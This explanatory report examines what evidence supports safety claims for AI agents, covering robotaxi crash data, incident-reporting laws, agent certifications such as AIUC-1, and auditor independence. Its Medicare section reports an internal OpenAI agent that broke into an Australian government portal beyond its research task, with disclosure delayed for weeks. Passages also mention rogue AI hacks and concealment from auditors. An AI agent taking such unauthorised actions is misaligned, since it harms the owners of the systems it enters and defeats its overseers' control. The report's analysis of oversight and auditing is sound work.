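Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, appears to have achieved an improvement of that size. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) analysed 7.1 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. The results were 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had, and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police.

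Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and injuries in single-vehicle crashes also fell significantly. Waymo put the reduction in injury crashes at intersections at 96%. The baseline was human driving on ordinary streets in the cities where Waymo operates.

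Waymo employed the people who did the comparison, but they took the crashes from reports that federal rules require the company to file, so outsiders can check much of the work. Insurance claims provide a second check, because the people who file them usually have no ties to Waymo and want money from it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles, in which claims for property damage were 88% lower than for human drivers and claims for bodily injury were 92% lower. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver-assistance systems. Waymo's staff also helped write the insurance study, with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

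*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types across every company that files federal reports, so it doesn't need mileage data. The pattern agrees with Waymo's results, but the method can't show how often crashes happen.

The human baseline may also be a weak point. People don't report every crash, so researchers raise the human figures to compensate, and a larger correction makes the robotaxi look better. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that a quarter of injuries go unreported. If Waymo's researchers had made a correction of that size when none was needed, an 80% reduction in injuries would shrink to about 73%. Disputes about reporting could therefore change the estimated reduction in injuries but are unlikely to eliminate it.

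Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026, which is too few to show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Even with no deaths, that distance would show only that the rate is below 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is still above the national human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

Evaluators of AI agents have much less evidence than evaluators of self-driving cars. Every car's exposure can be measured in miles, but requests don't work as a common unit for agents, because a request to a refund agent has little in common with a request to a coding agent. A crash leaves visible damage, and usually another driver, a police officer or an insurer has reason to report it. A customer who receives a forbidden refund has little reason to do so. Robotaxi companies must report crashes even when someone else caused them, while most companies that run agents have no similar duty.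 Researchers also know roughly how often people crash, but the shop probably doesn't know how often its own clerks pay forbidden refunds. It could find out by having an accountant recheck a few thousand of their decisions. Until it knows that rate, it can't tell whether 1 in 10,000 would be an improvement.

### When the worst part of a report is missing

Crash reports are useful only if they are complete. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report and later lost its business.

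Cruise's staff met regulators the next day and played a video of the crash, but didn't mention the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, found that the staff had meant to let the video show the dragging without describing it themselves, although a poor internet connection had interrupted the playback. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the federal road safety regulator.

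That month California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The company later paid $112,500 to the state's utilities commission and $1.5 million to the federal regulator. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later, citing cost and competition. The fines came to about $2.1 million on a project that had cost billions, so losing the permits was a much heavier penalty.

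Without the last 20 feet, the report described an accident that another driver had caused and that the robotaxi could hardly have avoided. It left out the dragging, which resulted from a decision by Cruise's software. The omission also weakened every other report from the company as evidence, since a reader who has found one such omission must assume that there may be more.

A late report can do similar damage, as a breach of an Australian government website shows. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, running without the safeguards that public models usually have, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament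 to reconstruct what happened next.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a routine check of the inbox | 84 |
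| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, which is a good use of old logs. But the company then took at least 29 days to tell the victim, and it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after that email.

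OpenAI reported that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

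In early September, the public record of OpenAI's agents did not include an incident that had happened eleven weeks earlier. The most recent part of any incident record has this weakness, because some failures have happened that nobody has reported yet. The breach was announced after 97 days, which is longer than the three months covered by the refund shop's claim. With a delay like that, a buyer could learn almost nothing about those three months from a clean record on their last day. A supplier should therefore state when each incident happened and when somebody found it, so that a buyer can judge how much of the recent record may be missing.

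### What the law requires companies to report

Three laws require some developers to report serious incidents to a government. California's law is already in force, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains its text. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets out its reporting rules. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 or later.

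| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if they operate in New York | Providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| What counts | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | The same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law |
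| How fast | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | For high-risk systems, 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for the most widespread cases; for general-purpose models, "without undue delay" |
| What the public sees | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | A yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | No general duty to publish reports |

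The American definitions are narrow. A "catastrophic risk" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases such a risk. The Medicare breach killed nobody and caused no damage on that scale, so neither law's definition seems to cover it. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face also fell outside SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called its narrow scope a mistake.

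If the definitions had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August under New York's rule and by 27 August under California's, counting from 12 August, instead of writing on 10 September. But every deadline starts when the developer learns of an incident or has reason to suspect one, so none would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach. A company that looks less carefully may never trigger a deadline.

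OpenAI has since proposed a partial remedy. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass an outsider's security and compromise its confidential information. The Medicare breach closely fits that description. Requiring this monitoring would improve the incident record more than a shorter deadline would, because a larger share of failures would be detected.

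These laws offer very little to someone choosing a refund agent. New York's duties don't apply to companies that only use other developers' models or build products on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) listed only two publicly known developers above California's threshold, OpenAI and xAI.

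Buyers won't learn much from the official summaries either. Both states exempt the individual reports from their public records laws. Johnson (2025), writing for the news site CalMatters, points out that the public won't be able to tell from California's anonymised summary which models were involved. The law also doesn't require the summary to include how much people used those models. If the first summary, due on 1 January 2027, lists no incidents, this could mean that the models caused no harm of the listed kinds, or that such harm went unnoticed or unreported.

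Fines give developers a reason to report honestly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation in California, and at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. These fines are small for companies with revenues in the billions. Cruise's experience suggests that losing a licence can matter more than a fine, but neither state's law requires developers to hold a licence that the state could revoke for a bad report.

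### What public incident databases select

Volunteers and international bodies have tried to fill the gap with public databases. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone. Most are links to news stories, and editors decide which become entries. The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that finds cases by scanning the news automatically.

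Both databases therefore depend on what journalists hear about and consider worth printing. A chatbot that insults a customer of a famous airline has a good chance of being included. A forbidden $180 refund on a lamp has almost none, and neither does a leak that the company quietly fixes. Suppose two suppliers' agents each cause 1,000 failures, and the press reports 2% of the failures at the famous supplier but only 0.1% at the obscure one. The databases would contain 20 incidents for the first and one for the second. A rising total over several years is just as hard to interpret, because the use of agents and the number of reporters covering them have both grown.

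These limits matter little to a reader who uses the databases to learn how agents fail rather than how often. The cases are particularly useful to people who write tests. The refund shop could go through the customer service entries, list every way an agent gave away money or information, and check whether its 300 scenarios include each one. It could then plant the same errors in the clerks' review list to see whether the clerks notice them.

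## When a certificate or an outside audit adds evidence

The refund shop writes its own claim, runs the tests and keeps the logs and incident records. A buyer who doesn't want to take the shop's word can ask for an attestation, which is a signed statement by an outside party that it has checked a claim. The buyer has to find out which claim was checked before giving the attestation any weight, because a company that sells agents can hold several respectable attestations, none of which covers how often its agent does something wrong.

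### What SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 cover

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service provider's controls, such as its rules for who can log in to its systems and how it approves software changes. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria that licensed independent accountants use to assess these controls (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A "type 1" report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a "type 2" report also covers whether they worked over several months.

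The SOC 2 criteria may soon change. The AICPA is taking comments on a draft update until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation manages its use of AI. Aprio (2026), an American accounting firm that certifies companies against the standard, says it requires organisations to establish, implement, maintain and continually improve such a system. A shop whose agent made many wrong refunds could still meet these requirements by running a sound process for finding and correcting them.

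AIUC-1 certifies a particular agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser notes that SOC 2 leaves out the agent-specific risks that AIUC-1 targets, such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions.

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
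|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider examines | A provider's controls over its information systems | An organisation's system for managing AI | A particular agent and the controls around it |
| Who writes the criteria | AICPA | The standards bodies ISO and IEC | AIUC |
| Who does the checking | A licensed accounting firm | A certification body | AIUC runs the technical tests, and an audit firm reviews the other evidence |
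| Who approves the checkers | State licensing boards | National accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| What a buyer of the refund agent could learn | Whether the shop restricts who can change payment records | Whether somebody is responsible for reviewing wrong refunds | How the agent responded to attempts to make it misbehave |

All three can be useful. If the shop's log is the main evidence about a disputed refund, a buyer should care whether staff could have edited it, and a SOC 2 auditor can check that. But the shop claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests end in a forbidden payment, and only the tests behind AIUC-1 come close to checking that claim.

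### Inside an AIUC-1 certification

AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Requirement D004, which myctrl.tools reproduces in *Third-party testing of tool calls*, matters most for the refund agent. The agent's supplier must have outside experts test at least every three months whether the agent takes unauthorised actions, opens restricted information or makes decisions beyond its intended scope. As evidence, the supplier provides a report with the risks tested, the methods, the findings and a timetable for repairs.

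D004 specifies how often testing happens but doesn't set a maximum failure rate. Two agents could both satisfy it even if one failed ten times as often as the other, as long as both suppliers documented the failures and tracked the repairs. A buyer therefore learns more from reading the test report than from knowing that the supplier has one.

Some other requirements can be met without a test. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the controls against helping with cyberattacks or catastrophic misuse require the company to "implement or document guardrails". Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some safety and society controls, and advises buyers to look at the specific testing behind them.

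An agent's supplier first chooses an auditor and agrees on what the certificate will cover. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that helped develop the scheme, AIUC's staff then help the supplier fix gaps in its policies and software, and run the technical tests before the audit. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that AIUC has accredited, says its auditors review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. AIUC also tests the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to provoke a failure, and then decides whether to issue the certificate. CompliancePoint estimates that a company with AI governance already in place may need only five to ten weeks.

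Fin, a company that sells a customer service agent, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate lasts 12 months if testing continues at least every three months. Fin adds that AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so two certificates issued in the same year may be based on different versions of the requirements. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

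AIUC helps suppliers repair their agents before testing them, so a pass can mean that the certifier screens out unsafe agents or that it gets suppliers to fix the problems it finds. If nearly every applicant eventually passes, the certificate does little to separate safe agents from unsafe ones, and the buyer has to judge the improvement by comparing failures before and after the repairs. A certifier could show part of how well it screens agents by publishing how many applicants it refuses. It could also test deliberately weakened agents and publish how many it caught.

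The number of tests behind a certificate limits how low a failure rate it can support. The audio company ElevenLabs obtained AIUC-1 certification for its voice agents in February 2026. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports more than 5,000 adversarial simulations, modelled on documented failures of AI systems. If the agent had passed all of 5,000 independent simulations, its failure rate on simulations of that kind would probably be below about 1 in 1,700. If the tests were spread evenly over the six areas, the bound for each area would be weaker, at about 1 in 280.

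Neither figure measures how often the agent fails for ordinary customers, who mostly aren't trying to make it fail. To estimate that rate from the result, you would need to know how often customers try the same things.

ElevenLabs's business customers have deployed more than three million agents on its platform, for jobs such as sales and scheduling. Each agent can have its own instructions and tools, so a business that wants to rely on the certificate needs to find out whether AIUC tested a configuration like its own. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", as Zeltser observes, so it is largely up to the supplier to decide what counts as the agent and which one to submit for certification.

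### The certifier that also sells insurance

AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser cites a critic of the scheme, Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC earns more when more companies pass, and the audit firms depend on AIUC for accreditation and on suppliers for repeat business.

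Zeltser draws a comparison with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because claims against certified agents would cost AIUC money. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk" and that insurers can require companies to take certain steps.

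This reply is good but limited. The rating agencies didn't have to pay investors when a highly rated bond failed, whereas an insurer pays when it underestimates a risk. An insurer that covers many agents also sees claims from all of them, so it learns about rare failures that no single customer would see often enough to count.

The strength of the incentive depends on who pays the claims. According to AIUC's announcement about ElevenLabs, "leading insurers" provide the cover. If those insurers bear most of the losses, AIUC risks its reputation and future business when it certifies a bad agent, but much less of its own money. A buyer could ask what share of each claim AIUC pays. The policy also has to cover the harm the buyer cares about, and exclusions can rule that harm out.

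If the insurance does cover the right harm, its price indicates how rare the insurer thinks that harm is. Suppose an insurer agreed to repay every forbidden refund by the shop's agent for $6,000 a year. It would expect to pay out less than it charges, so if each forbidden refund costs the full $200, it must expect fewer than 30 a year. The agent handles 240,000 requests a year, which puts the expected rate below about 1 in 8,000. A premium of $60,000 would be compatible with a rate ten times as high. The insurer could be wrong, but unlike the shop, it would lose money by being too optimistic.

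Even an insurer with its own money at risk only cares about harm that leads to claims. If the agent reveals a customer's address and she never finds out, the insurer pays nothing. A policy that covers what the shop owes to other people may also exclude the shop's own losses from refunds it shouldn't have paid.

ISO/IEC 42001 separates the roles more clearly. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) checks the competence and impartiality of certifiers such as Aprio, but doesn't itself certify companies against the standard. General rules bar these certifiers from advising a client on the management system they certify. ISO/IEC (2025) adds requirements specifically for bodies that audit AI management systems.

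Audit firms' announcements can make this difference hard to see. Schellman (2026) called itself the first accredited auditor for AIUC-1 and mentioned its ANAB accreditation in the same press release, but that accreditation is for ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC itself accredits auditors for AIUC-1. Sensiba, for example, qualified through a "witness audit", in which AIUC watched it audit Cresta, a supplier of customer service software.

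AIUC gained an established partner in October 2026, when the AICPA joined it in offering a certification that the two describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The partnership would do most to answer Korman's objection if it gave someone other than AIUC the power to discipline auditors or recheck the tests.

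### What happened when researchers checked the certified

Researchers can measure whether certified companies behave better than others, and the best-known result is discouraging. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman examined the privacy seals that the company TRUSTe sold to websites. He matched TRUSTe's list of certified sites, and a much larger list of sites that people visited, with safety ratings from the company SiteAdvisor, which tested sites automatically. For instance, it downloaded their software to look for spyware and registered with a fresh email address to see how much junk mail arrived.

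Of the sites TRUSTe certified, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Untrustworthy sites were therefore about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to carry the seal, and seeing it should have made a careful visitor slightly more suspicious. Edelman attributed this to adverse selection. A site with a doubtful reputation gains more from a seal than a famous one does, and TRUSTe checked too little to keep the doubtful sites out.

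TRUSTe could reasonably reply that its seal concerned privacy practices, so a site could keep its privacy promises and still distribute unpleasant software. It could also point out that Edelman advised SiteAdvisor, whose ratings he used to judge whether sites were trustworthy. But unwanted email after registration is a privacy matter, and few visitors would have thought a seal with "trust" in its name covered only privacy.

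In 2014, TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it claimed to carry out.

Edelman found that a competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and that sites carrying it were somewhat safer than average, so the result doesn't apply to all certificates. The difference suggests asking how hard it is for a bad company to get a certificate, and buyers of agents can ask AIUC this too.

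Changing how companies hire and pay auditors can also make certificates more informative. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there had to have their pollution audited, and they normally chose and paid the auditor. Under this system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was often higher.

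For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers changed the arrangement:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common pool.
- Other teams repeated some of the measurements to check them.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

The auditors in this group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the plants that polluted most.

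Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the main comparison can't show how much each one contributed. The state's regulator could also punish plants that broke the limit, which gave honest reports more force than a private certifier's would have. An auditor can measure a chimney's emissions in one visit, but measuring an agent's failure rate near 1 in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of runs.

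Rechecking is the easiest part to copy for agents. Suppose an auditor invented one test result in ten, and a second tester, who can repeat each run exactly, redoes 30 tests chosen at random. The chance that all 30 results are genuine and the fraud goes unnoticed is about 4% (0.9^30). An auditor who knows somebody will recheck has a good reason not to invent results.

### The allegations against Delve

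A dispute that began in March 2026 concerns audits that may not have taken place as described. Delve, a startup reportedly valued at $300 million, sold software that helped companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other attestations. An anonymous writer (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*) accused the company of faking compliance for hundreds of customers. According to ComplianceHub, the evidence included a leaked spreadsheet with clients' draft audit reports, and 493 or 494 of the SOC 2 reports in it were essentially identical. The reports were allegedly written in advance, regardless of each client's controls.

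Delve disputes the claims. The business magazine Inc. reported that the company attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Inc. also reported allegations that Delve had fabricated evidence and passed the certification work to unaccredited firms overseas. Several customers, including the software company Lovable, announced that they were moving to rival platforms. Their departure shows that they had lost confidence, but it doesn't confirm the allegations. Workplace Privacy Report draws lessons from the affair for companies that rely on SOC 2 reports, but treats the dispute as unresolved.

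Templates could explain much of the shared text, because every SOC 2 report addresses the same criteria. They would not easily explain details that should differ between companies, such as the tests the auditor performed and the exceptions found, if the reports also shared them. The leaked reports were drafts, which an auditor might have changed before signing. To settle the matter, somebody would have to compare the signed reports with the auditors' working papers and with evidence from the clients' systems.

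If the allegations are true, those reports added no evidence, because a company with excellent controls and one with none would have received the same text. Buyers can protect themselves to some extent by checking the audit firm's licence, asking the firm directly whether it issued the report, and reading the section on tests and exceptions. If a report describes a complicated company in terms that would fit any other, it is worth calling to ask about it.

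### How deeply an auditor can look into an AI developer

The shop's agent runs on a model that another company trained, so part of the evidence a buyer needs is inside that company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of the developers of the most capable models. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in her conclusions, not how safe the developer is, so an auditor could in principle be highly confident that a developer's safeguards are poor.

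| Level | Access | Duration | Estimated cost | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a system through its ordinary interface, and some non-public information about it | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Low: the auditor largely takes the company's word |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the system's internals, samples of training and test logs, incident information and staff interviews | At least several months | $1 million or more | Can catch carelessness and cherry-picked tests, but may miss long-running concealment |
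| AAL-3, high | All models, with authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Can catch most concealment, unless someone compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Full access, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Designed to catch deliberate deception by a determined company with large resources |

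Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as very uncertain. They wrote in January 2026 that AAL-1 was the peak of current practice and that auditors had carried out early pilots. They expected investment to make AAL-2 feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027.

Even the lowest level, AAL-1, adds some evidence. The paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that, in a three-week evaluation, the auditor found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This conclusion covers only what the auditor's method could find in three weeks, so it doesn't rule out abilities that a more skilful tester would have found. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model being audited is the one customers use.

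Much of the work concerns what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an audit's findings are correct for the part it examined but not for the whole. One such error is auditing a developer's best-behaved product while a riskier system runs elsewhere in the company. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was internal and lacked the usual public safeguards, so an audit of only the company's public products would not have covered it. Another is assuming that parts that are safe separately are also safe in combination. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when a harness lets it chain many tool calls.

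Outside testing in 2026 mostly fits the lower end of the scale, though some of it mixes levels. The UK AI Security Institute tested models with the developers' cyber filters switched off, which is AAL-1 access. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack went further by reading internal transcripts and questioning staff. But they depended on OpenAI to supply complete records, so their work is closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2 in resistance to deception.

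How much evidence an outside audit adds also depends on whether the assessors choose their own methods. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, distinguishes assessors who use their own methods from those who add to a developer's capacity for internal assessments. Those who add capacity can help find more problems, but those who use their own methods are better placed to notice what the developer's tests miss.

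Brundage and colleagues want independence rules that become stricter with each level. They propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor, as happened in Gujarat. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors. Some of the people behind the proposal would benefit from it, including two who work for AIUC and others who belong to organisations that evaluate AI systems.

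An audit of this kind would make no financial sense for the refund shop alone. Even AAL-1 costs at least $300,000, while the shop expects to lose at most $1,200 in three months if its claim is true. A model developer can spread the cost over all its customers, but the audit would cover the developer's practices, so the shop would still have to test its own configuration.

### Rules and pledges on outside audits

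Existing laws often don't require an outside audit of the product a buyer is considering. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require an independent audit. The EU's AI Act lets providers of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III assess for themselves whether they comply with its rules.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed state oversight of AI auditors and certifiers. AB 1405 would have created a system for enrolling AI auditors with a state agency and reporting their misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. Such protection makes lenient certifiers more attractive to developers, so a scheme like this depends heavily on the state's willingness to withdraw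 a certifier's designation.

In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company that stopped cooperating with its auditor would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty under the accord.

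Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Evaluators who work inside a company for months could get much more access than is typical of AAL-1. How much more depends on whether they can search records without asking first, choose their own questions, and publish criticism the company dislikes without losing access. Evaluators who see only what the company selects would still have to trust the company about the rest.

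### Reading a certificate for the refund agent

Suppose the shop offers its refund agent to another retailer in September, with a certificate from an outside body. The retailer reads the certificate and the test report it is based on.

| Item | What the retailer finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The model version and instructions named in the shop's safety claim | The tests concern the agent on offer |
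| Tools | Order lookup, email and payment | The certificate doesn't cover the voucher tool that the agent also has |
| Dates | Tests from 4 to 15 May; certificate valid for 12 months; retests every three months | The retailer should ask for the August results |
| Exclusions | Orders that arrived in more than one parcel | The tests couldn't have revealed the mistake in the lamp case |
| Failures found | 9 forbidden payments in 1,500 adversarial attempts; after a correction, none in 300 | The correction may have worked, but 300 attempts are too few to be confident |
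| Who paid | The shop, which also chose the certifier | The retailer should ask about earlier attempts and other certifiers |
| Who can withdraw it | The certifier, if it learns of a serious failure | Someone has to tell the certifier |

Before the correction, 0.6% of the attempts succeeded. If the correction had done nothing, the certifier would still have had about a 16% chance of seeing none succeed in 300 independent attempts of the same kind (0.994^300). The clean repeat is encouraging but could easily be luck. Taken alone, it supports a failure rate below about 1 in 100 for such attempts, far from 1 in 10,000 for ordinary requests.

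The retailer shouldn't count the nine failures too heavily against the shop, because they suggest that the tester tested thoroughly. The exclusion of orders that come in several parcels is more worrying. If these make up a fifth of the retailer's orders, the retailer needs to test them itself or have the certifier extend the scope.

The retailer could also ask the certifier directly how many applicants it has refused, whether the shop failed an earlier assessment, and whether the shop saw the test scenarios in advance. If the shop has forbidden the certifier to answer, the retailer should give the certificate less weight.

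The power to withdraw a certificate is useful only if the certifier learns of failures. The shop discovered the forbidden $180 lamp refund in July, and that single mistake probably wouldn't justify withdrawal. But if the shop found fifty such payments and had no duty to report them, the certifier would have no reason to act, and its public register would keep listing the certificate as valid until the following May. To prevent this, the retailer can use its own contract to require the shop to report every forbidden payment to the certifier and the retailer within a fixed number of days.

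## Keeping the evidence valid when the agent changes

The certificate the retailer read is valid for 12 months, but the shop may replace the agent it describes within two weeks. The agent's behavior can change in four ways, some easier for the shop to see than others.

| What changes | Example at the refund shop | What the shop can see |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The supplier replaces it with a newer one | The change, if the supplier announces it |
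| Instructions, tools or permissions | A manager adds a voucher tool | The change, if staff log every edit |
| The agent's memory or procedures | The agent stores a note that customers like quick refunds | The stored text, but not how it will affect later requests |
| The behaviour of users and attackers | A story that wins refunds spreads online | Only the effects on requests and payments |

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that safety cases have traditionally assumed that the system and the evidence are fairly stable and that people manage each change. At the shop, only its own staff's edits fit these assumptions well.

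The shop can catch an unannounced model update by sending the agent the same few hundred test requests every day and comparing the results. Some variation is normal, but if thirty requests that always ended in a refusal now end in a payment, the shop should call the supplier. A fixed set of test requests can't reveal a change in what customers ask about, so the shop also has to watch the real requests, for instance by counting how many concern orders that arrived in several parcels.

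### Why two weeks of use is too little

If the shop updates its agent every two weeks and receives 20,000 requests a month, each version handles about 9,230 requests. Even if no version makes a forbidden payment, and the clerks would notice any that occurred, the upper bound on each version's rate of forbidden payments is about 1 in 3,080. The count starts again with each new version, so the shop could continue for years without supporting its claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000, unless some of the evidence about earlier versions carries over.

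The shop could instead test every version from scratch, but the grading would take 500 hours every two weeks, enough to keep about six full-time clerks busy. Updating once a quarter would give each version 60,000 requests, but known faults would go unfixed for longer, and most of the evidence would still arrive when the version was nearly due for replacement.

### How much of the old evidence carries over

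The proof about the refund caps carries over completely when the supplier changes the model. The shop has to check it again only if the payment service or the agent's tools or permissions change.

Carrying over evidence about the failure rate requires an assumption about how much worse the new version could be. Suppose the old version completed 30,000 clean, independent runs, and the new one is at most *k* times as likely to make a forbidden payment. If the new version's failure rate is p, the old version's rate was at least p/*k*. Each clean run of the old version therefore counts as 1/*k* of a clean run of the new one:

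upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (clean runs of new version + clean runs of old version ÷ *k*)

| Assumption about the new version | Bound on the day of release | Bound after two clean weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than the old one (*k* = 1) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 13,100 |
| At most 1.5 times as bad | 1 in 6,670 | 1 in 9,740 |
| At most twice as bad | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 8,080 |
| At most ten times as bad | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,080 |
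| Could be any amount worse | None | 1 in 3,080 |

The requests and test results are the same in every row, so whether the shop can make its claim depends only on the assumption. On the day of release, it can make the claim only if it assumes that the update did no harm. A shop that expects updates should therefore start by collecting more evidence than its claim needs. With 60,000 clean runs of the old version, it could allow for a new version twice as bad and still claim 1 in 10,000.

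The allowance also compounds. If every update could double the failure rate, evidence from two versions ago counts for a quarter and evidence from three versions ago for an eighth. Even an endless series of failure-free two-week versions would then count as at most about 18,460 requests, which bounds the failure rate at 1 in 6,150. Such a series could support a bound of 1 in 10,000 by the end of each version's two weeks only if the shop assumed that no update raises the failure rate by more than about 44%.

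A small *k* is easier to defend if the change is limited. Correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's email template is unlikely to double the rate of forbidden payments, but a new model might. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) counts the past failure record of similar software as evidence that a statistical assessment can use. To use an earlier version's record for an agent, somebody still has to argue that the old and new versions are similar.

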